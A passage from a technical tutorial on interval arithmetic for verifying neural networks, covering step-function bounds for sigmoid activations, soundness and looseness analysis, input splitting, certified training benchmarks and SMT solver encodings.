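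van Emden and Moa carry out the same induction for expressions in general, over the depth of the expression instead of the number of layers. They wrote it down because they could not find a definition in the literature of what it means for an expression to compute a function, without which the statement is not quite a theorem. The general version also covers networks with connections that skip layers. Albarghouthi propagates intervals through such a graph node by node, taking each node after all the nodes that feed into it.

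The proof does not depend on how tight the rules are, so one layer can use step functions and the next endpoint evaluation, and neurons can have different tables or activations. If two rules both enclose the same quantity, so does the overlap of their intervals. A program can therefore compute both intervals and keep the larger lower bound and the smaller upper bound.

Step bounds need this version of the argument because they don't meet the stricter definition used by Xiang and colleagues, which requires an interval version of a function to return the function's exact value when the input interval is a single point. Under that definition, containment follows if a larger input interval never gives a smaller output interval. For the single input x = 0, the network above outputs σ(−1) − σ(0) ≈ −0.2311. Endpoint evaluation returns this value, but the steps return [−0.5033, 0]. This interval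 contains the exact output, so it is sound and the induction still holds, but a proof that relies on the theorem under the stricter definition doesn't apply to steps without changes.

Each assumption can fail in practice. If the input box describes pixels scaled from 0 to 1 but the deployed program feeds in values from 0 to 255, the output box may not contain the program's actual outputs. A single rule that fails to enclose every possible value also makes the argument invalid. The sign mistake above gives the interval [4, 11], which excludes the true value z = 2, and sound rules in later layers can't be relied on to correct the error. When arithmetic isn't exact, *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) shows that outward rounding protects interval propagation if the order of the network's additions is known, but gives no such guarantee if it isn't. The network a verifier analyses may also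 differ from the one that runs. To avoid this, *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) carries out interval propagation inside the proof checker Lean, using the same definition of the network that it executes.

### Larger boxes in, larger boxes out

Enlarging the input box never shrinks the output box, provided the rules and cut points stay the same. In the weighted-sum rule, lowering an lⱼ or raising a uⱼ either lowers the lower end of z or leaves it unchanged, because that end uses lⱼ only with non-negative weights and uⱼ only with negative ones. By the same reasoning, the upper end either rises or stays the same. In the activation rule, a smaller l gives the same lower step or a lower one, and a larger u gives the same upper step or a higher one. So each layer passes the next a box at least as large as before, all the way to the output.

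This property makes it safe to divide an input box. Each part lies inside the original box, so its enclosure lies inside the original enclosure, and together the parts still cover every input. In *Certified and accurate computation of function space norms of deep neural networks*, Gründler, Maibaum and Petersen (2026) use interval enclosures this way to bound integrals of a network over a region. They cover the region with boxes, compute guaranteed lower and upper bounds on each, and keep splitting boxes to narrow the gap between the bounds on the integral.

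The condition about cut points is a real one, because a refinement that moves them can give a smaller box a wider enclosure.

By the same property, the step enclosure for a whole network with increasing activations always contains the endpoint enclosure, whatever the input box and however fine the table. On the same pre-activation interval, the step rule returns an interval that contains the one from endpoint evaluation, so the step box contains the endpoint box after the first layer. Later layers preserve this containment, because enlarging a layer's input box never shrinks its output box, and using steps instead of endpoint evaluation can only enlarge it.

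If a method passes only boxes forward and can evaluate σ reliably, step functions therefore loosen the bounds without any benefit. A plain forward pass doesn't need the approximation method that *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* suggests combining with interval arithmetic to handle the sigmoid and tanh.

### What the calculation costs

Step functions do not make the forward pass much faster, because the activations are only a small part of the work. A layer with n inputs and m neurons needs about mn multiplications and mn additions in an ordinary forward pass. The centre-and-radius form needs two matrix products, Wc and |W|r, so it takes about twice as many of each. The matrix |W| has to be computed only once per network.

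For a layer with 784 inputs and 100 neurons, this takes 156,800 multiplications instead of 78,400. Converting between endpoints and centres adds about 3,300 additions, subtractions and halvings. Gowal and colleagues therefore estimate the total computation at about two forward passes.

*IBP Regularization for Verified Adversarial Robustness via Branch-and-Bound* (2022) gives four network evaluations for the same bounds. The count differs because of how the program handles the signs of the weights. Testing each weight's sign in turn also takes only two multiplications per weight, but matrix libraries run much faster without such tests. To avoid them, programs usually split W into a matrix of its positive entries and a matrix of its negative entries, with zeros everywhere else. Each end of the interval then needs a product with both matrices, which makes four products, and half of the multiplications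 are by zero.

Endpoint evaluation adds two sigmoid evaluations per neuron, or 200 for the layer above. Even if each one took as much computation as 50 multiplications, together they would add only about 6% to the matrix products. Step bounds replace these evaluations with 200 table searches, so they could save only a few per cent.

Interval propagation is attractive mainly because it takes little computation. According to the same 2022 paper, bounds with sloped lines can require a number of network evaluations proportional to the number of inputs. Gowal and colleagues were able to recompute interval bounds at every training step for networks with up to 17 million parameters. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, report that the best methods for training provably robust networks still rely on interval propagation, even though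 its bounds are comparatively loose.

### Where steps earn their place

Some networks already use step functions, because programs for small devices often replace the sigmoid with a lookup table to avoid computing exponentials, which take a lot of computation. *Verifying Quantized Neural Networks using SMT-Based Model Checking* (2021) shows that if an activation has slope at most λ on an interval of length L, a table of 1 + Lλ/ε evenly spaced samples keeps the error within ε. For the sigmoid on [−20, 20] with ε = 0.01, this gives 1 + 40 × 0.25/0.01 = 1,001 samples, spaced 0.04 apart.

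Evaluating the true sigmoid at the interval's endpoints is unsound for a program that uses this table. Suppose the pre-activation lies in [0.01, 0.03]. The true sigmoid ranges from about 0.5025 to 0.5075 there, but the program rounds its input to a neighbouring sample and returns either σ(0) = 0.5 or σ(0.04) ≈ 0.51, both of which lie outside that range. Step bounds with the samples as cut points give [0.5, 0.51], which contains both possible table outputs and the true sigmoid's range.

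The outer pieces help in the same way. The table in *Incremental Verification of Fixed-Point Implementations of Neural Networks* outputs exactly 0 for inputs below −20, a value that the true sigmoid never takes but that the left outer step allows. In both cases the stored steps must cover the table's entries as the program holds them, after rounding. (If the table never decreases and its rounding rule is known, evaluating the table itself at l and u is tighter still, but the result then covers only that one program.)

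A table of steps is also useful when nobody has verified the accuracy of the available exponential function. It needs only a fixed set of sigmoid values, which can be calculated to high precision and checked in advance. After that, bounding an activation requires only comparisons.

Constraint solvers are a more common reason to use steps. A solver limited to linear arithmetic can't express e^(−x), so it can't use the formulas σ(l) and σ(u) when l and u are unknown. It can handle a statement such as "if −0.5 ≤ z ≤ 0.5, then 0.3775 ≤ a ≤ 0.6225", with the constants rounded outward. The activation bounds are looser, but the solver keeps the equations between neurons, which a box discards. In the small network above, z₁ = 2z₂ − 1, so the solver can rule out z₁ = 1 together with z₂ = 0, which the box permits.

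Steps also give a natural way to split a problem into cases. Albarghouthi describes case splitting for ReLU, where each neuron has one case for each of its two straight pieces. If both cases lead to a contradiction, the whole problem has no solution. A sigmoid with step bounds has one case for each piece that its pre-activation interval touches. For z₁ in [−1, 1], the cases are [−1, −0.5], [−0.5, 0.5] and [0.5, 1]. In the middle case both ends are cut points, so the steps are as tight as endpoint evaluation.

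The interval for z₂ touches two pieces, so the two neurons have six combinations of pieces, of which only four can occur. For example, z₁ ≤ −0.5 requires x ≤ 0.25, while z₂ ≥ 0.5 requires x ≥ 0.5, so the solver can discard that combination without using the sigmoid.

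## Where the looseness comes from, and what reduces it

On the input interval [0, 1], the step enclosure of the small network y = σ(2x − 1) − σ(x) is 1.2649 wide, more than five times the width of the true range. The enclosure is too wide because interval arithmetic treats the two occurrences of x as independent, and because the steps move the ends of each pre-activation interval out to a cut point. Measuring these two effects separately is useful because a remedy for one often does not reduce the other.

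### Dividing the width by cause

The function y increases over [0, 1] because its slope is 2σ′(2x − 1) − σ′(x), where the first term is at least 0.393 and σ′(x) is at most 0.25. Its true range therefore runs from y(0) ≈ −0.2311 to y(1) = 0. Endpoint evaluation has no step error, so all of its excess width over this range is dependency loss. Any further width in the step enclosure comes from the steps.

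| Part of the width | Size | Share |
|---|---|---|
| True range | 0.2311 | 18% |
| Dependency loss | 0.4621 | 37% |
| Steps | 0.5717 | 45% |
| Step enclosure | 1.2649 | 100% |

*Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (Baader, Mirman and Vechev, 2019) uses the simplest case of dependency loss, x − x with x in [0, 1]. The answer is always 0, but interval arithmetic computes [0, 1] − [0, 1] = [−1, 1]. To reach the upper bound, the first x would have to be 1 while the second is 0.

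The same error occurs in the network, in a milder form. Endpoint evaluation gives y an upper end of σ(1) − σ(0) ≈ 0.2311, which requires x = 1 in the first neuron and x = 0 in the second. As x goes from 0 to 1, the first activation rises by 0.4621 and the second by 0.2311. The output subtracts the second activation from the first, so the true width is the difference between the two rises, but interval arithmetic adds them. The loss is therefore twice the smaller rise, or 0.4621. If the output neuron added the two activations instead, both would increase y as x rises, and there would be no loss.

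The steps widen the first activation's interval by 0.2995 and the second's by 0.2722. Because the output weights are 1 and −1, the output interval widens by the sum of these amounts. With cut points at −1, 0 and 1, only the dependency loss would remain, since it comes from the subtraction, not the sigmoid.

### Dependency loss in larger networks

Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, give an exact formula for dependency loss in networks with only linear layers. For two layers with weight matrices W₁ and W₂ and an input box of radius r, the smallest box around the true outputs has radius |W₂W₁|r, while interval propagation gives |W₂||W₁|r. The second radius can be larger because taking absolute values before multiplying prevents terms of opposite sign from cancelling.

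They call the ratio of the two radii the tightness. It is 1 when interval propagation is exact and approaches 0 as the bounds become useless. Without its sigmoids, the small network computes (2x − 1) − x. The two paths from x to y contribute 2 and −1, which add up to 1, while their absolute values add up to 3, so the tightness is 1/3. It is also 1/3 with the sigmoids and endpoint evaluation, because σ(1) − σ(−1) is exactly twice σ(1) − σ(0).

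In a two-layer linear network, interval propagation is exact for every input box only if all nonzero-weight paths from a given input to a given output have the same sign. Making all weights non-negative is sufficient but not necessary. Mao and colleagues show that under this condition, only 2d − 1 of the d² signs in a d × d product W₂W₁ can be chosen freely, which is 199 out of 10,000 for d = 100.

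The sign condition also makes endpoint evaluation exact in a network with one hidden layer of sigmoids. If all paths from an input to an output have the same sign, every hidden neuron's contribution to that output is largest at the same end of the input's interval. When this holds for every input, the output reaches its upper bound at one corner of the input box and its lower bound at the opposite corner.

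Ordinary networks are far from satisfying this condition. Suppose a hidden layer has n neurons and all weights are independent and normally distributed with mean zero. The n path contributions between an input and an output have random signs, so their sum typically grows like √n, while the sum of their absolute values grows like n. The tightness is about 1.25/√n, so with 100 hidden neurons the interval is roughly eight times too wide. Each further layer of the same size loosens the interval by about another factor of eight. Mao and colleagues prove that in deep linear networks before training, tightness falls polynomially with width and exponentially with depth.

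Measurements on trained networks show losses of this order. Szász and Bánhelyi (2024), in *Effective inclusion methods for verification of ReLU neural networks*, compared plain interval propagation with symbolic propagation, which carries a linear formula through the layers for each neuron and so keeps track of shared inputs. With input intervals of width 0.02, the average output width over six ReLU networks was 210 for plain intervals and 0.41 for symbolic propagation. The largest network dominates that average:

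| ReLU network | Plain intervals | Symbolic propagation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 layers of 50 neurons | 4.70 | 0.62 |
| 4 layers of 1,024 | 1,088.51 | 1.20 |
| 6 layers of 500 | 35.15 | 0.08 |
| 6 layers of 500, adversarially trained | 96.23 | 0.02 |

Symbolic propagation is sound but somewhat loose, so the plain intervals exceed the true ranges by at least these ratios. In the last two rows, adversarial training, which trains a network on perturbed inputs found by an attack, coincided with a narrower symbolic enclosure but a plain interval almost three times as wide. A network can therefore become more robust while its robustness becomes harder to prove with interval arithmetic.

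Remedies for dependency loss must restore some of the relations that a box discards. Symbolic propagation and sloped-line bounds do this with linear formulas. *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (2026) describes a more computationally intensive method, which minimises and maximises each pre-activation by solving optimisation problems that include the dependencies between neurons. Splitting the input box, described below, needs no new kind of bound.

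### How step error travels through the layers

In a deep network, each layer receives intervals that the steps have already widened and then adds step error of its own. To follow this, let δ be the vector of extra widths in a layer's incoming values, compared with endpoint evaluation throughout. Let λ be the activation's maximum slope, which is 1/4 for the sigmoid and 1 for tanh, and let g be the largest step height. The extra widths δ′ after the next activation satisfy

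δ′ ≤ λ|W|δ + 2g

for every neuron. The derivation takes three steps.

1. The weighted-sum rule multiplies widths by |W|, so extra widths of δ become extra widths of |W|δ in the pre-activations.
2. Suppose endpoint evaluation gives a neuron the pre-activation interval [l, u], and the step method gives it the larger interval [l′, u′]. Since the slope is at most λ, f(u′) − f(l′) exceeds f(u) − f(l) by at most λ times the extra width.
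3. The upper step at u′ is at most g above f(u′), and the lower step at l′ is at most g below f(l′). Together they add no more than 2g.

An output layer without an activation only multiplies the extra widths by |W|. In the small network, the tallest step has height σ(2) − σ(0.5) ≈ 0.2583 and the input has no extra width, so the extra width is at most 0.5167 for each activation and 1.0334 for the output. The output's actual extra width is 0.5717. The bound is larger because it assumes that every interval ends at the worst place in a tallest piece.

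Whether the error shrinks or grows with depth depends on λs, where s is the largest sum of absolute incoming weights for any neuron. If λs is below 1, each layer damps the error it receives, and the extra width never exceeds 2g/(1 − λs). If λs equals 1, the bound grows by 2g per layer. Above 1, it grows exponentially. For a sigmoid network with the 34-piece table of equal output spacing, where g = 1/34, the bound on the extra width of an activation is:

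| Largest weight sum s | λs | After 1 layer | After 3 layers | After 5 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.059 | 0.103 | 0.114 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.059 | 0.176 | 0.294 |
| 8 | 2 | 0.059 | 0.412 | over 1 |

The bound grows with depth when the weight sum s exceeds 4 for the sigmoid or 1 for tanh. A neuron with 100 incoming weights of average size 0.1 has a weight sum of 10, so the bound grows in most networks of practical size. Halving g halves the bound at every depth but doesn't change the growth rate. For the sigmoid, a bound above 1 on the interval width carries no information, since all outputs lie in [0, 1].

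For saturated neurons, whose pre-activations stay far from zero, the output interval widens much less than this bound allows. Suppose step error widens a pre-activation interval from [5, 7] to [4.5, 7.5]. At the sigmoid's maximum slope of 1/4, the extra width of 1 could add 0.25 to the output width. But the sigmoid is nearly flat in this range, so evaluating it at the endpoints of the wider interval adds less than 0.005.

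Steps can even prevent incoming error from widening the output. In the 34-piece table, both [5, 7] and [4.5, 7.5] lie in the right outer piece, so widening the input from the first to the second doesn't change the output interval. But that interval is 0.0294 wide, compared with 0.0058 for endpoint evaluation on [5, 7].

This matters when many saturated neurons feed the same neuron. A hundred of them, with outgoing weights of magnitude 0.5, would give the next pre-activation a width of 1.47 with the step functions and 0.29 with endpoint evaluation. Placing the cut points further out would remove most of the difference.

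### Splitting the input box

Dependency loss shrinks when the input box does. If x ranges only over [0, 0.5], the two neurons can disagree about its value by at most 0.5. We can therefore divide the box into parts, compute an enclosure for each and take the smallest interval that contains them all. For the small network, this leaves the following excess over the true width of 0.2311:

| Equal parts | Excess with endpoint evaluation | Excess with the fixed steps |
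|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4621 | 1.0338 |
| 2 | 0.2311 | 0.5305 |
| 4 | 0.1141 | 0.5305 |
| 8 | 0.0565 | 0.5305 |

With endpoint evaluation, doubling the number of parts roughly halves the excess. For n parts, the lowest value in the combined enclosure comes from the first part and the highest from the last, so the excess is exactly

[σ(1/n) − σ(0)] + [σ(1) − σ(1 − 1/n)].

For large n, this is close to (σ′(0) + σ′(1))/n ≈ 0.447/n.

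The same holds for deeper networks. Each layer multiplies widths by at most λ|W|, so the enclosure of a part is at most some constant times as wide as the part itself. The enclosure also contains at least one true output, so it extends beyond the true range by at most its own width. When Szász and Bánhelyi used input intervals five times as wide, the plain interval enclosures became 5 to 5.6 times as wide for the three ordinary networks with three or four layers, and 9 times as wide for the ordinary network with six.

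Splitting need not be uniform. To prove that y < 0.06 on [0, 1], we start with the whole interval, which gives an upper bound on y of 0.2311. This is too high, so we split the interval in half. The half [0, 0.5] gives an upper bound of 0 and needs no more work. The half [0.5, 1] gives 0.1086, which is still too high, so we split it again. Its two halves give 0 and 0.0519, which completes the proof with three parts instead of the four that uniform splitting would need. The saving can be much greater in larger problems, where most of the input box often needs little splitting.

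We cannot prove some true properties however finely we split the input. The output y of the small network never exceeds 0, but it equals 0 at x = 1. If the last part has width h, the computed upper bound on y there is σ(1) − σ(1 − h), which is positive for every h > 0. Splitting can therefore prove y < c for any positive c, but not y ≤ 0.

Dividing each of m inputs into k parts produces kᵐ boxes, so the computation grows exponentially with the number of inputs. For the robot arm network of Pulina and Tacchella, which has six joint angles as inputs, four parts per angle make 4,096 boxes, which a computer can process quickly. For an image with 784 pixels, halving every interval makes about 10^236 boxes. A program can instead split only the inputs that affect the output most, but this helps little when hundreds of pixels each contribute a small share of the width.

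### The floor under fixed steps

The right-hand column of the table stops improving after the input interval is split into two parts, because the step functions leave the bounds loose even at a single input. At x = 0.4, for example, the pre-activations are −0.2 and 0.4. Both lie in the piece from −0.5 to 0.5, so both activations get the interval [0.3775, 0.6225]. Their difference gets the interval [−0.2450, 0.2450] after outward rounding, although the true output is −0.1485. Splitting the input cannot tighten this interval, because the input is already a single point.

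With these cut points, even splitting into infinitely many parts leaves a combined enclosure of about [−0.5033, 0.2583], which is 0.7616 wide. Endpoint evaluation gives a width of 0.6932 without any splitting. One pass with accurate sigmoid values can therefore give a tighter enclosure than any number of boxes run through a coarse table.

Lowering the floor requires finer steps. With N steps of equal height, each activation interval at a single input has width at most 1/N, and the output interval of this network has width at most 2/N. For N = 34, the output width is at most 0.059, instead of 0.49. A solver can also add cut points only where a proof has failed. For each part of the box, a program could even place cut points at the ends of every pre-activation interval, which removes the floor.

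A quick way to tell which remedy a failed proof needs is to run the step method on one input from the box, such as its centre. Endpoint evaluation would return a single number there in exact arithmetic, so all the width of the step result is step error. If this result is nearly as wide as the enclosure for the whole box, splitting will achieve little and the table needs more cut points. If it is much narrower, most of the enclosure's width comes from dependency loss or real variation in the output, and splitting is worth trying.

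### What intervals can and cannot certify

Finer steps and smaller boxes can tighten the bounds for a fixed network. Looseness also depends partly on the weights, because two networks can compute the same function and have different interval enclosures. Baader and colleagues give two ReLU networks for the function that equals 1 up to x = 0, falls in a straight line to 0 at x = 1, and stays there. On [0, 1], interval propagation returns the exact range [0, 1] for one network and [0, 1.5] for the other. This raises the question of whether every function has a network whose weights give tight bounds.

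Baader and colleagues prove that, for any continuous function f on a closed and bounded set of inputs and any tolerance δ > 0, there is a ReLU network that stays within δ of f and whose interval enclosure on every box in that set extends at most δ beyond the true range of f at either end. *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues, 2020) extends the theorem to a large class of activations that includes the sigmoid and tanh.

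Both proofs cut the graph of f into thin horizontal slices and build a separate subnetwork for each slice. Each subnetwork's output stays between zero and the height of its slice, even in interval arithmetic, so each slice adds at most its own height to the looseness of the bounds. In the construction by Baader and colleagues, at most four slices add any looseness on a given box.

Wang and colleagues build their slices from sigmoids with very large incoming weights, which make the curve almost a vertical jump. Subtracting one jump from another gives a function close to 1 on a chosen interval and close to 0 outside its neighbourhood. The intervals stay narrow because nearly all the neurons are saturated on any small box, even though the error recursion above would give enormous widths for such weights.

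*The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2021) proves a result that seems to contradict this. Suppose a network's output must be negative at every point less than 1 away from −2 or 2 and positive at every point less than 1 away from 0, and interval propagation must be able to prove this for every radius below 1. No ReLU network of any size or layout meets both requirements.

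The network is continuous, and its output has to be positive between −1 and 1 and negative just outside, so the output is 0 at both −1 and 1. Mirman and colleagues show that whenever a network takes the same value at two inputs, some closed interval strictly between them has an enclosure that contains this value. Some closed interval strictly inside (−1, 1) therefore has an enclosure containing 0. Any interval that contains it does too, including [−r, r] for some r < 1, so interval propagation cannot prove that the output is positive on [−r, r].

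A small network makes the problem concrete:

y = 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which equals 1 − |x|.

This network has the right sign at every required input. For x in [−r, r], the true range is [1 − r, 1]. Interval propagation treats both ReLU terms as able to equal r at once and returns [1 − 2r, 1], so it cannot prove that y is positive once r reaches 0.5.

The two theorems are compatible because they differ in whether the radius or the network is fixed first. For any fixed radius r < 1, applying the universality theorem to 1 − |x| with δ smaller than 1 − r gives a network that interval propagation can certify at radius r around all three points. A radius closer to 1 needs a smaller δ and, in general, another network. The impossibility theorem rules out a single network that works for all radii below 1.

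The looseness arises when each box is propagated in a single pass. If [−r, r] is split at 0, only one ReLU in the small network is active on each half, and the enclosures become exact. Two passes, one for each half, then certify every radius below 1.

Networks with one hidden layer face a stricter limit. Mirman and colleagues consider points spaced 2 apart on a line with alternating signs. For a required radius α between 0 and 1, interval analysis cannot certify any ReLU network with one hidden layer on ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 such points, which is 9 points for α = 0.5 and 25 for α = 0.1. The order of choices does not explain the gap here, because the radius is fixed, but the universality constructions use more than one hidden layer. Mirman and colleagues prove their theorems for ReLU and remark that they extend to any monotone bounded activation, which would cover the sigmoid and tanh.

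In *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) study networks that use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds numbers, as real programs do. For any target function on inputs between −1 and 1, continuous or not, they construct a network whose interval enclosure equals the exact range of the rounded function on every box, with δ = 0. The theorem covers the sigmoid and tanh, provided the program returns their correctly rounded values.

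This does not refute the impossibility theorem, which relies on infinitely many inputs. There are only finitely many floating-point numbers between −1 and 1, so once the three-point problem is scaled to fit this interval, there is a largest radius below the limit. A network that works for this radius works for all smaller ones.

None of the existence theorems offers a practical way to find such a network. The constructions over the real numbers tile the input space with a grid, so their size grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Wang and colleagues also prove that, for networks with outputs between 0 and 1, finding the ends of the output range to within δ is NP-hard for every δ below 1/2. For δ of at least 1/2 the problem is trivial, because [1/2, 1/2] is always close enough. If interval-friendly versions of arbitrary networks were easy to construct and run, approximating the original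 networks' ranges would be easy too. Having a robust network is therefore not much help in finding an equivalent one that can be certified with intervals.

### Training networks for tight intervals

Training can push a network towards weights for which interval arithmetic gives tighter bounds. The standard method, interval bound propagation (IBP), uses interval propagation with endpoint evaluation during training. For each training example, it computes an enclosure of the outputs over a small box around the input, then adjusts the weights to improve the worst case that the enclosure allows.

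Step bounds are unsuitable for training a network on its bounds, because training follows the slope of the bounds with respect to the weights, and a step function is flat everywhere except at its jumps. A network can instead be trained with endpoint evaluation and verified with step bounds afterwards, where smaller values of |W| would also slow the growth of step error.

Mao and colleagues found that IBP training raises tightness almost to 1 in ReLU networks, while training without interval bounds hardly changes it. They attribute part of the accuracy loss to the sign condition, since a network whose paths must agree in sign can represent fewer functions. Wider networks gave better certified results, but deeper ones did not.

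CROWN-IBP, an older variant of IBP, computes the final output bound with sloped lines. Newer methods give up some tightness to gain accuracy. MTL-IBP averages the interval loss with the loss on an attacked input. SABR propagates a smaller box around a point that an attack has found. This box doesn't cover all the permitted inputs, so the bounds computed during training may not hold for all of them, and a separate verifier has to check the finished network.

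Kaulen and colleagues retuned all these methods in 2026 and compared the results with those of CTBench, a 2025 benchmark. The table shows their results on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each pair gives the percentage of test images that the network classifies correctly, then the percentage for which a verifier also proves robustness. The two radii are 2 and 8 brightness levels out of 255.

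| Training | 2/255, CTBench 2025 | 2/255, retuned 2026 | 8/255, CTBench 2025 | 8/255, retuned 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 67.49 / 55.99 | 69.18 / 55.99 | 48.51 / 35.28 | 50.98 / 35.35 |
| CROWN-IBP | 67.60 / 57.11 | 76.33 / 60.94 | 48.25 / 32.59 | 52.47 / 34.41 |
| SABR | 77.86 / 63.61 | 80.15 / 64.44 | 52.71 / 35.34 | 56.06 / 34.26 |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82 / 64.41 | 79.87 / 64.54 | 54.28 / 35.41 | 54.18 / 35.27 |

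At the smaller radius, the newer methods beat plain IBP by about ten percentage points in accuracy and eight in certified accuracy. At the larger radius, the best certified accuracies are all close to 35%. Baader and colleagues give 32.04% as the best result in 2018, so the improvement over eight years is about three points.

Retuning greatly reduces accuracy on CIFAR-10, where Hwang and colleagues give figures of over 99% for ordinary networks and 51% to 56% for the retuned networks at the larger radius. Only part of this loss comes from making the intervals tight, because making a network robust can lower its accuracy whatever the method of proof. The loss is small on easier data. For handwritten digits and a radius of 0.3 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, Kaulen and colleagues report an IBP network that classifies 98.52% of images correctly and is proven robust on 94.00%.

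These percentages are inflated because Kaulen and colleagues followed the common practice of tuning on the test images. When they tuned on separate images for CIFAR-10, the results were almost always worse.

The proven figures also depend on a much stronger verifier than interval propagation. That verifier combines sloped lines with case splitting and ran for up to 1,000 seconds per image. Kaulen and colleagues retrained SABR with its originally published settings for radius 2/255 and certified 46.29% of the images using sloped lines alone. The original publication reported 62.84% with a complete verifier.

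The evidence comes almost entirely from ReLU networks. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) notes that the certified training methods it surveys use standard feedforward ReLU networks, apart from a separate family with special architectures. The IBP formulas apply unchanged to the sigmoid and tanh, but the accuracy figures may differ. A sigmoid network can narrow its intervals by saturating its neurons at large positive or negative inputs, whereas a ReLU is flat only for negative inputs. Saturation also flattens the slopes that training relies on, so it is hard to predict whether a sigmoid network would lose more or less accuracy than a ReLU network for equally tight intervals.

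## Giving the steps to a constraint solver

Interval propagation loses precision because a box records one interval per variable and no equations between variables. A constraint solver works on the equations, so it can rule out combinations of values that a box allows. Most work on step bounds uses a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, a program that takes a logical formula containing arithmetic and searches for values that make it true. It either returns such values, called a solution, or reports that no solution exists.

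### What the solver can work with

Leofante and colleagues describe an SMT solver as two programs that alternate. A SAT solver assigns true or false to each comparison in the formula, such as z₁ ≤ −0.5, so that the formula's logic is satisfied, without checking the arithmetic. A theory solver then checks whether any numbers fit those assignments. If none do, it returns the comparisons whose assignments conflict, and the SAT solver adds a rule that excludes that combination.

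In the small network y = σ(2x − 1) − σ(x), with z₁ = 2x − 1 and z₂ = x, the statements z₁ ≤ −0.5 and z₂ ≥ 0.5 contradict each other. Once the theory solver has found this contradiction, the new rule excludes every later choice that contains both statements. In a network with many neurons, one such rule can exclude a very large number of combinations.

The usual theory for neural networks is linear arithmetic, which allows sums of variables with constant coefficients and comparisons between them. Each formula describes a finite collection of regions with flat sides. The graph of the sigmoid is curved, so no formula describes it exactly, but one can describe ReLU, whose graph consists of two straight pieces. *Verifying Quantized GNNs With Readout Is Decidable But Highly Intractable* (2025) sorts activations by whether linear arithmetic can express them exactly before verifying a set of graph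 neural networks, and marks GELU as incompatible.

Some solvers accept exponentials, but it was still unknown in 2023 whether any algorithm could settle every question about sigmoid networks. That year, Isac, Zohar and colleagues proved in *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* that this question is equivalent to an open problem of the logician Alfred Tarski. *Verisig* (2018) had shown that such an algorithm exists if Schanuel's conjecture, an unproved statement in number theory, is true. It had also proved, under mild assumptions, that one exists for networks with a single hidden layer. Pulina and Tacchella justified their steps by calling theories with such functions undecidable, a stronger claim than these results support for the sigmoid.

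Step bounds avoid the problem because they have finitely many pieces. This leaves finitely many combinations to check, and each one gives a set of linear inequalities, which an algorithm can always decide. The search can still be slow. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) proves that even a robust variant of verification is NP-complete for the sigmoid, tanh and GELU.

### Writing the steps as formulas

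The formula has a variable for each input, pre-activation, activation value and output. For the claim that y < 0.25 on [0, 1], it joins four parts with "and":

- the input box, 0 ≤ x ≤ 1
- the network's linear equations, z₁ = 2x − 1, z₂ = x and y = a₁ − a₂
- the step bounds that connect z₁ to a₁ and z₂ to a₂
- the negated claim, y ≥ 0.25

The step bounds are implications, one for each piece. With the cut points −2, −0.5, 0.5 and 2, and constants rounded outward to four decimals, the implications for the first neuron are:

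- if z₁ ≤ −2, then 0 ≤ a₁ ≤ 0.1193
- if −2 ≤ z₁ ≤ −0.5, then 0.1192 ≤ a₁ ≤ 0.3776
- if −0.5 ≤ z₁ ≤ 0.5, then 0.3775 ≤ a₁ ≤ 0.6225
- if 0.5 ≤ z₁ ≤ 2, then 0.6224 ≤ a₁ ≤ 0.8808
- if z₁ ≥ 2, then 0.8807 ≤ a₁ ≤ 1

The second neuron gets the same five with z₂ and a₂.

An increasing activation has a shorter equivalent encoding, with two rules for each cut point c, "if z ≥ c, then a ≥ σ(c)" and "if z ≤ c, then a ≤ σ(c)", and the bound 0 ≤ a ≤ 1 added once. Between two neighbouring cut points, the first rule at the left point gives the lower step and the second rule at the right point gives the upper step. Each rule has a single condition, so the solver has fewer comparisons to handle. The constants need outward rounding here too.

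Implications also protect against the common programming mistake of leaving a piece out of the table. No rule applies on the missing piece, so the activation can take any value there, which is loose but sound. If the encoding instead lists the pieces as alternatives ("z is in piece 1 and a is in its interval, or z is in piece 2 and …"), a missing piece makes the formula false for every input that needs it, and the solver can report a claim as proved without considering those inputs.

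### Why "no solution" is a proof

Suppose some real input x in the box violated the claim. Running the network on x gives a value for every pre-activation, activation and output. These values satisfy the input constraints because x is in the box, and the linear equations because the network computes them that way. They satisfy the implications because the step bounds are sound, and the negated claim because x violates the claim. They therefore solve the whole formula. So if the solver proves that the formula has no solution, the claim holds for every real input in the box.

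A solution found by the solver may be a spurious counterexample, because it must respect the steps but need not satisfy a = σ(z). Finding one therefore does not prove that the property fails.

### The small network again

Each of the four combinations of pieces that can occur corresponds to a quarter of the input interval:

| x | a₁ | a₂ | y = a₁ − a₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0, 0.25] | [0.1192, 0.3775] | [0.3775, 0.6225] | [−0.5033, 0] |
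| [0.25, 0.5] | [0.3775, 0.6225] | [0.3775, 0.6225] | [−0.2449, 0.2449] |
| [0.5, 0.75] | [0.3775, 0.6225] | [0.6225, 0.8808] | [−0.5033, 0] |
| [0.75, 1] | [0.6225, 0.8808] | [0.6225, 0.8808] | [−0.2583, 0.2583] |

(Values to the nearest fourth decimal.)

Together the four cases give [−0.5033, 0.2583]. Passing boxes forward with the same steps gave [−0.7616, 0.5033]. The upper end of the box result occurs only when a₁ = 0.8808 and a₂ = 0.3775. The solver rules out this combination because it requires both x ≥ 0.75 and x ≤ 0.5.

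Splitting the input interval in half gave the same enclosure as the solver, so a solver isn't necessary here. A solver becomes useful when there are many inputs, because it splits on the pieces of the neurons' step functions and can leave most input intervals unsplit.

The solver's enclosure is still wider than the one from endpoint evaluation, but adding cut points at −1, 0 and 1 makes it the narrower of the two. The first neuron's steps then end at σ(−1) and σ(1) instead of σ(−2) and σ(2), and the enclosure becomes [−0.3536, 0.1086]. Its width is 0.4622, compared with 0.6932 for endpoint evaluation.

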